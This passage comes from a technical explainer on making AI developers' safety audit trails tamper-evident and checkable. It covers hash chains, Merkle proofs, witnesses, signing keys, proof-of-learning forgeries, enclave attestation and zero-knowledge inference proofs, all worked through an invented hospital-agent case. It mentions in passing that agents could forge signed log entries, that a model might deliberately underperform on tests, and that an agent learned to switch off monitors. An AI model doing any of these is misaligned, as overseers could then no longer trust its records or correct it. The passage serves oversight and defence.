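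A developer can also use a timestamping service, which receives a hash, adds the current time and signs both. However, someone might bribe the service to use an earlier date. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, describes two schemes that address this. In one, each timestamp includes information from the one before it, so the service can't insert a backdated document without breaking the link between the timestamps on either side. Surety, a company Haber and Stornetta later founded, published a weekly hash in the classified pages of the New York Times, so a forger couldn't have changed an old record unnoticed without replacing that issue in every library.

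### Signatures by each writer

A digital signature can establish who wrote an entry, which a hash can't do because anyone can compute one. The writer signs the entry with a private key that only she holds, and readers check the signature with the matching public key. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signatures for deployments where several people or organisations write to the same log.

Signatures make rewriting harder if each writer signs the previous hash together with her own entry. To change test report 61, the culprit would then need new signatures from the report's writer and from everyone who signed a later entry, including Hallam. Some of them may refuse, and some may have left the company. But signatures don't prevent the company from deleting the newest entries, so anchors are still needed.

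### Checking one entry among a million

A chain is awkward for an investigator who wants to check a single entry. To connect Hallam's risk acceptance to an anchor from December, she would need every entry the company had logged since March, including trade secrets and other customers' data. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains.

The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates with which websites prove their identity. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates, and sometimes issue one to the wrong party. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define two calculations:

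leaf = HASH(0x00 ‖ entry)

node = HASH(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The first turns an entry into a leaf at the bottom of the tree, and the second joins two hashes into the one above them. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes that keep the two apart. Without them, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, and the rest go to the right. A tree with seven entries has this shape:

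```
             root
           /      \
         k          l
       /   \      /   \
      g     h    i     j
     / \   / \  / \    |
     a b   c d  e f    |
     | |   | |  | |    |
     1 2   3 4  5 6    7
```

Suppose entry 4 is Hallam's risk acceptance, and the regulator has held the root since the evening the company logged entry 7. The developer gives the investigator entry 4 and the three hashes c, g and l, which together are called an inclusion proof. She then calculates:

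| Step | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 1 | d = HASH(0x00 ‖ entry 4) |
| 2 | h = HASH(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d) |
| 3 | k = HASH(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h) |
| 4 | root = HASH(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l) |

If her result matches the regulator's copy, she knows the entry was in the log that evening in exactly this wording, without having seen any of the other six entries.

The proof grows by only one hash each time the log doubles. A log with 1,048,576 entries (2<sup>20</sup>) has 20 levels below the root, so the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

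Short entries need a precaution because their hashes can reveal their contents. If entry 3 could only be "approved" or "refused", the investigator could hash both words and see which one gives c. The logging software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before it computes the hash.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains every entry from an older one, unchanged and in the same order. When the example log had four entries, its root was k. To show that the log with seven entries extends it, the developer supplies one hash, l, and the regulator checks that HASH(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l) gives the new root. If anyone had altered one of the first four entries, k would be different and the check would fail.

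Other sizes take a little more work. With three entries, the old root was HASH(0x01 ‖ g ‖ c), and the proof consists of c, d, g and l. The regulator first rebuilds the old root from g and c, then uses all four hashes to build the new one. Laurie and colleagues state that a proof for a log of *n* entries needs no more hashes than log<sub>2</sub>(*n*), rounded up, plus one. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the limit is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, which is small enough that a regulator could check every hour that a developer had only added to its log.

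Certificate Transparency's logs are public, so a website's owner can search every new entry for certificates she never requested. Outsiders could check a developer's private safety log for alteration, but they couldn't read the entries to look for ones that seem wrong.

### Different logs for different readers

Suppose the developer keeps two logs, and Hallam's risk acceptance includes the objection from the head of agent safety in only one of them. The developer shows that log to the health regulator and the other to its insurer. Each log has valid proofs and adds entries from hour to hour without changing earlier ones, so neither reader notices the discrepancy.

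A dishonest log operator can show different readers different versions of the log, which computer scientists call equivocation. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can evade their checks this way. They suggest that readers compare the root hashes they have received, a technique known as gossip, but leave the method for others to define.

If the regulator and the insurer hold different roots for the same number of entries, at least one log is false. If the company signed both roots, the signatures prove the deception, and the company can't blame a reader's copying error. If the logs have different lengths, the readers can ask the company for a consistency proof, which it can't produce if the logs conflict.

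Readers who don't know of each other won't compare the roots they receive, so some systems appoint outside organisations, called witnesses, to check roots routinely. Each witness keeps a copy of the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers reject any root that doesn't have enough witness signatures.

Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. The company could get one log signed by witnesses A, B and C and another by C, D and E, so only C would have to cheat by signing both. If readers require four signatures, any two groups of four share at least three members (4 + 4 − 5), and all three would have to cheat. However, under this stricter rule, two witnesses with broken servers could hold up every new root.

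Witnesses see only hashes, so a frontier developer could use its rivals as witnesses, and they would have a strong incentive to report a discrepancy. Rivals might learn something from the number of entries, which could rise sharply before a release. The developer can hide most of this by sending roots at fixed times and adding dummy entries when activity is low.

### Tools that could carry the record

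Developers can already get much of this as free software. Sigstore is a service for signing software without a long-lived private key. An engineer logs in with her usual account, Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes, and she signs with a temporary key that her computer then discards. The signature goes into a public log built on a Merkle tree.

In April 2025, Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released version 1.0 of a library for signing AI models. It hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. NVIDIA uses the same format to sign the models it publishes in its own catalogue. In an audit trail, the signed list would tie a checkpoint such as step 186,500 to one exact set of files. This works best for models that people download, because a customer who sends questions to a model on the developer's servers never receives the files and can't hash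 them.

Sigstore's public log could also reveal that an unreleased model exists, along with the e-mail address of the engineer who signed it. The library therefore accepts ordinary private keys as well, but a company would have to protect those keys itself.

A newer standard, known as SCITT, can handle statements of any kind, including approvals and test results. It began with the software industry, where a buyer may want to know who built, tested and approved each component. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also publishes the Certificate Transparency standard, approved SCITT in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its formal standards track.

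Hallam's computer would sign her statement accepting the risk and send it to a transparency service, which an outside organisation could run. The service would check the signature and apply its published rules on what it accepts. It would then add the statement to its log and return a receipt containing an inclusion proof and the service's signature. Anyone who trusts the service's public key could check the receipt without contacting the service again.

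Receipts would be particularly useful to staff who object to a decision. If the head of agent safety files a dissent and keeps the receipt, she can prove that the entry was in the log even if the company later removes it and denies that it existed.

The service needn't see what the company writes, because Birkholz and colleagues allow a statement to contain only a document's hash when the document is too large or too sensitive to send. This also helps with patients' data, because the company can delete a transcript when its retention period ends and leave the hash in the log, which remains intact.

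The time of registration is more reliable than the date on a statement, since somebody could sign a statement dated 2 March and register it in July. Birkholz and colleagues warn that statements may not have entered the log in the order they were signed. A company can also register the same statement with several services, so an investigator doesn't have to trust any single one.

Certificate Transparency was designed so that browsers would eventually refuse certificates missing from the logs, which gives website owners a strong reason to log theirs. A hospital's software could similarly reject any model update that arrives without a receipt for the developer's approval. In the invented case, that rule would have blocked the May update because nobody had renewed the risk acceptance.

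Work on applying SCITT to AI was still at the proposal stage in November 2026. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists one finished standard, a document on software interfaces that is in final editing, and dozens of related drafts. Several concern AI agents. Others describe ways to record a model's refusals, the decisions behind a software release, or the criteria for an evaluation before it is run. Anyone can submit a draft and most never become standards, so the number of drafts shows interest among engineers rather than adoption by AI developers.

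### Who holds the keys

A signature can reveal that a log was altered only if the private key is protected. An engineer who can use the log's key can sign a second version of the log, and an agent with the same access could do so much faster. This is plausible, given the falsified logs at OpenAI. Neither the people nor the agents whose actions the log covers should control the key that signs it.

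For personal signatures, by contrast, Hallam has to control her own key, because otherwise the company could approve a release in her name. A developer would therefore need several kinds of key.

| Key | What it signs | Who holds it | Who must not be able to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Approvals, waivers, objections | The person, on a device that she has to touch for each signature | Agents on her computer; IT administrators |
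| Collector | Entries that software writes | A logging service on a separate computer | Training engineers; the agents the service records |
| Log | The newest root | A small security team or an outside provider | Executives and engineers whose decisions are in the log |
| Witness | Roots the witness has checked | Outside organisations | The developer |

The touch requirement in the first row matters because executives increasingly let agents work in their accounts. If Hallam's key were an ordinary file on her laptop, an agent with access to her e-mail might be able to approve a release, and its signature would be indistinguishable from hers.

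The logging service should fill in and sign each entry itself, preferably from events it observes directly. It can protect its signing key from theft by keeping it in a hardware security module, which signs data but never releases the key. However, the module will sign whatever the service sends it, so an agent that takes over the service can still produce false entries with valid signatures.

Anchors limit how much of the record an intruder can alter undetected. An intruder who takes over the logging service in June can write anything from then on, but any altered February entries won't match the February roots that outsiders already hold.

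Birkholz and colleagues require operators to use each key for only one purpose and to replace it at suitable intervals. They allow a service whose key has been stolen to roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. This suits software components because their makers can register them again. It would be a poor choice for safety decisions because a rollback would also remove genuine entries, and an engineer might want those entries removed. A developer should instead keep the doubtful entries, mark them, and continue with a new key.

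### When signatures age

Lawsuits and investigations can take years, and in that time a signature scheme that was secure may become breakable. Somebody who could work out Hallam's private key from her public key in 2034 could sign a new risk acceptance and date it 2 March 2026. Both the forged and genuine signatures would pass the check, so a reviewer could no longer rely on either.

This became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which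 are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

Outsiders disagree about which algorithms to worry about. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to new cryptographic standards immediately. It told them to find and remove several methods, some widely used to sign software, but didn't describe any as broken (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA had already specified larger keys in earlier guidance, so the presence of 256-bit curves on the new list doesn't point to a new attack.

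An audit trail could easily depend on the algorithms in dispute. The example statement in the SCITT standard uses a signature method that usually runs on one of the curves Valsorda suspects, although SCITT also allows others.

Hashes are probably safer. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, SLH-DSA, relies entirely on hash functions and can use SHA-256. If the findings don't weaken that standard, they presumably don't weaken SHA-256 either. The hash chain, the Merkle tree and an anchor in a regulator's files would then still help detect alteration, even if none of the log's elliptic-curve signatures could be trusted.

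A developer can protect a record from the ageing of its signatures by signing it again with a newer algorithm while the old one can still be trusted. Suppose the developer signed its log with an elliptic-curve algorithm throughout 2026. In January 2027 it hashes the entire log, including the old signatures and the public keys needed to check them. It signs the hash with a post-quantum algorithm and has its witnesses do the same. A reviewer in 2034 can then check the new signatures to confirm that the old ones already existed in January 2027, and so were not forged after that date.

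The new signature helps only if nobody could forge the old kind before January 2027. A reviewer has little evidence for judging this, because the companies aren't publishing exactly when they found the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the developers that would keep audit trails, knew of the weaknesses before the public did. They have restricted access to the findings, and nothing suggests that either could forge a signature in practice or tried to. But a cautious investigator would rely more on plain hashes that outsiders received during 2026, because a forged signature can't change those.

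Re-signing takes little work, since one signature on the root covers every entry below it. A developer could do it once a year and again whenever cryptographers report a serious attack. In October 2026, NIST published its final plan for the change, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that the plan deprecates elliptic-curve algorithms and RSA, another older method, after 2030. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order from June requires post-quantum signatures on high-value federal systems by 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027, which would be a natural time to re-sign older records.

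The new algorithms may also become less secure over time. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's researchers used a Claude model in July 2026 to significantly weaken HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature method that no production system used. Anthropic also published theoretical results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. NIST (2026) assessed those results and remained confident in its standards.

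A developer could sign each root with two post-quantum schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both, which rely on unrelated mathematics. With common settings, the two signatures take up about 11 kilobytes together, so signing every hour for a year would add less than 100 megabytes.

Changing the hash function takes more work. Laurie and colleagues don't allow a log to switch algorithms, so the operator has to freeze it and start a new one. The developer would need to hash the original entries again with the new function while the old one was still secure. It can't do that for a transcript it has deleted, so that entry would still depend on the old hash.

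### Entries that were false from the start

The risk acceptance required a conversation with each customer before the agent started work. Suppose the hospital's account manager logs "call completed" on 4 March but never made the call. He signs the entry with his own key, the service returns a receipt, and four witnesses sign the root that evening. In August the investigator checks the inclusion proof and finds it valid. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only who made it. To find out whether the call took place, she would have to ask the hospital.

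## How a record can be checked against the run it describes

The hospital can tell the investigator whether the account manager ever phoned, but nobody outside the company watched training run 7 or the biology test in February. Suppose the developer had promised to keep a collection of virology papers out of the training data, used them anyway, and left them off the list. Or suppose a tester ran the biology test on a weaker checkpoint, got 44.2%, and entered that score beside the hash of step 184,000. Either false entry would still have a valid signature and anchor.

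A checker can check a record against the run it describes by repeating part of the computation, relying on a statement about the work signed by the chip that did it, or asking the developer for a mathematical proof that the result is correct.

### Repeating a sample of the training

Training changes a model's weights, which are its numerical parameters, in many small steps:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

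The gradient measures how the model's error on the current batch of data changes with each weight, and each training step uses it to adjust the weights slightly in a direction that reduces the error. Anyone who starts from the same weights and uses the same data and settings should end up with almost the same weights.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check a training record by repeating parts of the run, intended partly to let the owner of a stolen model prove who trained it. The developer logs the starting weights, checkpoints at regular intervals, the order of the data, a hash of each data item and the training settings. The checker picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the earlier one and repeats the training steps. She accepts the segment if the resulting weights are within a set distance of the later checkpoint.

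Repeating every segment would cost as much as the original training, so she takes a random sample. If a share *p* of the segments is forged, one random pick misses them with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* picks all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Her chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments of equal length and the developer forged 100 of them. Re-running 20 segments chosen at random takes about 2% of the compute used for training and catches the forgery 88% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>).

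| Forged segments out of 1,000 | Chance of detection with 20 re-runs | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 100 | 88% | 29 |
| 10 | 18% | About 260 |
| 1 | 2% | 950 |

The formula allows the checker to pick the same segment twice. The last column is for a checker who picks each segment at most once, which makes a difference when she re-runs a large share of the training.

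Sampling is therefore good at exposing large lies, such as a training history that the developer mostly made up. But the virology papers might fit into a single segment, and 20 re-runs would almost certainly miss them.

The sample must also be random, and the developer must hand over a hash of the whole history before learning which segments the checker will pick. Otherwise, the developer could forge the segments that won't be checked.

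At frontier scale the cost is substantial but not prohibitive. In their June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang assume a budget of $100 million for a training run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Re-running 2% of it would cost about $2 million. Each checkpoint takes up about 810 gigabytes, so storing a thousand would cost roughly $16,000 a month at $20 per terabyte. Repeating a segment also requires the training software's internal state, which adds to the storage cost. The developer has to keep all the checkpoints in full, not just their hashes, at least until the checker has drawn her sample.

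### Rounding errors and the forgeries they allow

Even without tampering, two training runs with the same data and settings usually end with slightly different weights, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers at once, in an order that can vary from run to run, and the small differences build up over many steps.

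Hardware can cause differences when a segment of training is rerun, so the checker has to accept approximate matches. Jia and colleagues set the tolerance above these differences but below the distance between two models trained separately on the same data. A forger can try to produce a false record whose errors stay within that tolerance.

Within months of the proof-of-learning scheme's publication, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported a way to forge a training record that passed its check. The researchers started from a finished model, made up a series of earlier checkpoints, and slightly altered the training examples until the false history passed. This took less computation than honest training would have.

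Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, disputed part of that result. They couldn't get one of the attacks to work, and found that another succeeded only if the forger chose the interval between checkpoints, which the checker should set. But they also built new forgeries that worked under a range of settings and took a fraction of the computation the earlier ones needed.

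Some of these forgeries exploited a shortcut that Jia and colleagues had suggested to save work. The checker would re-run the largest updates in each pass through the data, because they expected a false history to contain suspicious jumps. A forger who knows this rule can steer the checker towards genuine segments. Choosing updates at random removes that weakness but not the one caused by the tolerance. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training works.

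The sampling formula also assumes that every forged segment fails when the checker re-runs it. If half of them would pass, 100 forgeries are only as easy to catch as 50 that always fail, and the chance of detection with 20 re-runs falls from 88% to about 64%.

Developers can reduce the tolerance by making training exactly repeatable. If every step repeats exactly, the checker can just compare hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that exact repeatability slowed the training of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight of NVIDIA's widely used H100 chips. Repeatability is harder to achieve for larger models because developers often split each layer among several chips, and the existing settings that make those chips add in a fixed order reduce the bandwidth between them by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to avoid this loss but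 haven't yet shown that it works.

### Checking which data went in

The early attacks assume a thief who wants to forge a training history for less than the cost of training. A frontier developer with something to hide is more dangerous because it did train the model, has all the genuine checkpoints, and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes proof-of-training-data, a protocol designed to catch a developer that lies about the data it used. Before training, the developer commits to a random number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. This prevents the developer from searching for a starting point or an order that would lead from a false dataset to the real model. After training, the developer gives the data, code and checkpoints to a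 trusted checker.

The checker can re-run segments as before, but she also has a cheaper test that she can apply to every segment. Language models briefly memorise text they have just trained on. For any item of data and any checkpoint, she calculates:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the item

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so unusually low loss on an item is a sign that the model has memorised it. In experiments on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to about one billion parameters, memorisation peaked at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the data, then gradually faded. The pattern was clearer in the larger Pythia model. If a developer made up a checkpoint or listed data it never used, the peak should be missing.

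The checker can also estimate how much of a segment the developer skipped. She measures how much the model's memorisation of a set of unseen texts rose during the segment, and finds the level that 10% of those texts fall below. If the model trained on all the listed data, very few of the listed items should fall below that level. If 4% do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the segment (4 ÷ 10).

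These tests can add as little as 1.3% to the computing power used in training, and in the experiments they caught the known attacks on proof-of-learning. But Choi and colleagues describe them as a first proposal without a proof of security. They also accept that a check that uses little computing power will almost certainly miss a change to a few items.

The memorisation test covers only items on the developer's list, so it would miss any virology papers left off that list. To find them, the checker would have to re-run the segment in which the model trained on them. If she already suspected that collection and had a copy, she could instead test the model's memorisation of the papers directly.

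### Repeating an evaluation

Repeating an evaluation takes much less computing than repeating a training run. If the investigator's technical adviser had the model saved at step 184,000, the 120 questions and the recorded settings, she could run the biology test again. A score near 44% would support the entry, while a score of 60% would expose a mistake or a lie. Language models' answers are partly random, so hers are unlikely to be identical to the originals unless the log includes the random seeds and the software always produces the same output from the same seeds and settings.

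*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) describes a way to check individual answers. The software computes a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values as the model writes. Small changes in those values change the fingerprint only slightly, unlike an ordinary hash, so the check can tolerate rounding differences and still detect an altered model. The developer could store a fingerprint beside each of the 2,400 answers in the February entry, and the adviser could compare a sample with her own results.

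For any of these checks, the developer has to trust an outsider with the model, and often with the training data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes reducing the risk by re-running the work in a facility with no connection to outside networks, where small, simple devices would control what information leaves. A developer might still refuse to send the model, its most valuable file, to a building it doesn't control.

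### Chips that sign for the test they ran

Hardware attestation could remove the need to show anyone the model. An attestation is a signed message from a processor that identifies the program the processor is running. Processors that support attestation have a protected area, called an enclave, with encrypted memory meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens inside.

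Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to run safety tests for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. Their protocol has four main steps:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image. The chip hashes the image and signs the hash, together with a new public key for the enclave.
2. The developer and the auditor compare the hash with the published image. They then encrypt their files so that only the enclave can open them. The developer sends the model, and the auditor sends the questions and scoring code.
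3. The enclave hashes the files, runs the test and produces a score.
4. The chip signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, questions and code. The enclave adds the statement to a transparency log.

The developer can't train the model to answer the questions because it never sees them, and the model stays hidden from the auditor. Another enclave can later serve the same model to customers. This enclave won't start if the model's hash differs from the one in the test statement, and it attaches a signed statement to every reply. The hospital could then have used its saved replies from June to identify the exact model and its test results.

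Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests. They had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, which probably explains part of its lower accuracy.

| Measure | Enclave on an ordinary processor | Ordinary processor without an enclave | Graphics chip, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
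| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

According to the costs in the paper's table, the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as a graphics chip. The paper gives the extra cost as 21.7 times, but that figure compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor without an enclave.

The February evaluation allowed 2,400 answers of up to 16,000 tokens each, or at most 38.4 million tokens. At the prototype's speed, one enclave would take about eight months to generate that many, while the graphics chip would take a little over two days. Both times are for a model far smaller than any frontier model.

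Most of the delay comes from the ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect the extra cost to fall to about five times on graphics chips with built-in enclaves, such as the H100, but they didn't test one. They also noted that enclaves couldn't yet span several graphics chips, which a frontier model would require.

Adoption seems to be at an early stage. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post that reviews vendors' documents, describes a design that Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published in June 2025 and called a sketch. In that design, a server releases decryption keys only to machines whose software matches an approved measurement. According to the post, a company can show an auditor an ordinary log in practice.

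Researchers have broken enclaves several times. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour, interfere with it while it runs, or make it treat one part of its memory as another. A checker can reject statements from software versions with known flaws, but that doesn't help with statements she accepted before anyone found the flaw.

Physical access is a more serious problem for an audit trail. According to noze, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 protection covers. A developer that tests its own model in its own data centre has the machine, skilled engineers and a reason to cheat. Running the test in a neutral data centre would be safer. The parties could also repeat it on chips from several manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break every one of them. But this would put the model in several enclaves, and a thief could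 steal it by breaking any one of them.

The checker also has to trust the manufacturer, whose key signs the statement. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this unsuitable for agreements between countries, because only a few companies control the chip designs. They estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

Even a perfect enclave covers only what happens inside it. The February evaluation used web search and sent its answers to a separate grading model. That model would need its own enclave, and the auditor would have to keep a copy of every search result, because the chip can't detect whether the developer tampered with the web pages.

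### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer could use one to prove that a model with a particular fingerprint gave a particular answer, without showing the checker the weights or relying on a chip manufacturer.

It may seem odd that checking a computation can be much easier than doing it. A method that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s shows how this is possible. Suppose somebody multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns, and says the result is C. Doing the multiplication again in the usual way takes about a trillion multiplications. Instead, the checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, *r*, and tests whether:

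A × (B × *r*) = C × *r*

This takes about 300 million multiplications. If C is wrong, it passes each test with a probability of at most one half, so its chance of passing 20 tests with different random columns is below one in a million. Most of a language model's running time goes to multiplying tables like these. Freivalds's method reveals all three tables to the checker, though, so a zero-knowledge proof needs further mathematics to hold the developer to one set of weights without revealing them.

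For years, it took developers far too long to produce a proof. Kaizen and ZkAudit, two systems from 2024, proved that training had followed the stated procedure, but only for models much smaller than current language models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list other early results. ZKML took about an hour to prove one run of a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters, and zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion. VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds to prove a single step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model of that size. A frontier run has millions of steps, and they cite an estimate that proving one would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training.

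Progress has been faster for inference (running a finished model). *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on verification, reports that researchers had been closing the speed gap for about two years. Then, on 2 November, Anthropic and researchers at several other institutions released FlashProve, which produces proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to confirm that a reply came from the model the provider named, not from a cheaper substitute or an attacker.

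The provider first computes a commitment, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact set of weights. Computing it takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers around 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). The provider then answers requests as usual and generates proofs afterwards in batches. The customer's software checks each proof against the commitment.

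Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a public Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Most of the measurements below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Measure | FlashProve on one H100 |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second with 24 requests at a time; about 17 with a single request |
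| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Graphics chip time, compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much; 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number when run in batches. The two systems may have used different hardware, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of several thousand times.

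Proving every reply would take 72 times the normal chip time, which is impractical for a company, but a regulator can check a sample instead. Suppose the provider sends the regulator a hash of every request and reply, and the regulator then asks for proofs of one in every 10,000. The proofs would then add less than 1% to the provider's chip time. A service with a million requests a day would have to supply 100 proofs a day. If it secretly sent 5% of its traffic to a different model, the regulator would have a 99.4% chance of catching it on any given day (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>).

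This would help close the gap that Abraham and Bucknall found between the models companies test and those they serve. The developer could put the commitment to the model's weights in its evaluation entry, and an outside evaluator could check that customers receive replies from the same weights. The proof wouldn't reveal changes to the filters or tools around the model.

The limit of 1,024 tokens rules out most of the records in the hospital case. An agent working through a queue of failed tasks can easily read and write many times that amount, and so can a model writing a long answer in the February evaluation. If a later version could handle long answers in pieces of 1,024 tokens, taking the same time per token, one H100 would need about four days to prove all 38.4 million tokens. Checking all 37,500 proofs would take about a week, but the adviser could check 44 of them in under 13 minutes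 and have a 99% chance of finding a false one if one in ten were false.

FlashProve also has a security advantage over attestation. Razzaq reports that it relies on hash functions and that Anthropic expects it to resist quantum computers. Chip manufacturers often sign attestations with elliptic-curve algorithms, which the discoveries of December 2026 have put in doubt.

The main risk is a mistake in the software. Anthropic's Claude model helped build FlashProve, and the team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the protocol's main security properties. The release includes a slow verifier tied to the Lean proofs and a fast one for everyday use, and both gave the same result on every test proof. Pogorelec writes that the team still doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

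Nobody has formally checked the part of FlashProve that generates the proofs. This is more worrying for the developer than for the investigator, because a mistake there might leak information about the weights or make an honest proof fail, but a sound verifier would still reject a false proof. FlashProve is a month old, so outside experts have had little time to attack it, and Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

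### Extending the proofs to training

No system yet provides such proofs for a frontier training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think one is possible if the developer proves only the steps that an auditor picks at random. Before training, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights:

fingerprint = H(H(design) ‖ root of the dataset ‖ root of the starting weights)

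Here H is a hash function, and each root is the top hash of a Merkle tree. During training, the chips also hash intermediate results at every step. When the auditor picks a step, the developer runs it again and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the results match the hashes it published earlier.

A dishonest developer could still publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place on its machines. To detect this, the auditor would attach devices to the network that hash the traffic between computers during training. The developer's proof would have to match that traffic as well as its own records.

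According to the proposal, all this would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the calculations exactly repeatable. Its estimate for a working demonstration is about three years, and the proposal lists 13 unsolved problems. The cost estimate combines measurements on smaller systems with assumptions about software that doesn't exist yet, so it is much less certain than the figures for FlashProve.

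The design also leaves out a lot of what frontier developers do, including training across several data centres, models that use only part of their network for each token, and reinforcement learning. If the hospital's agent learned to switch off monitors because of a faulty scoring rule, it did so during reinforcement learning.

### Which entries an outsider can check

None of these methods can establish that the February test was a good one. A checker could confirm the score by repeating the test or verifying a proof of every answer, but she still wouldn't know whether one more prompt would have raised it to 60%, or whether the model had deliberately done badly. Another team could prove the original effort inadequate by finding a better prompt, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that the effort was adequate.

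The table applies to the methods as they stood in early December 2026.

| Claim in the log | Can an outsider check it? | Method and main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| This file is the checkpoint in the entry | Yes, at frontier scale | Compare hashes; the checker needs the file |
| This checkpoint got this score on these questions | Yes, at frontier scale, if the developer gives the checker the model | Repeat the test. Attestation avoids sharing the model, but the prototype used one with 8 billion parameters |
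| This model wrote this reply | Partly: on a model with 400 billion parameters, for requests of up to 1,024 tokens | FlashProve; too expensive for every reply |
| The model trained on the listed data, in the listed order | Only on small models | Re-run a sample and test memorisation; neither has a proof of security |
| A training step was correct, though the model stays secret | Only on small models | Zero-knowledge proof of one fine-tuning step, at 13 billion parameters |
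| The training data included nothing else | No | With 20 re-runs, one false segment in 1,000 escapes 98% of the time |
| The log includes every run | No | All these methods start from a run that the developer has disclosed |
| The testers tried hard enough | No | A better attempt can disprove the claim, but nothing can prove it |
| The approver read the evidence before signing | No | There is no computation to repeat |

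## How missing records can be found

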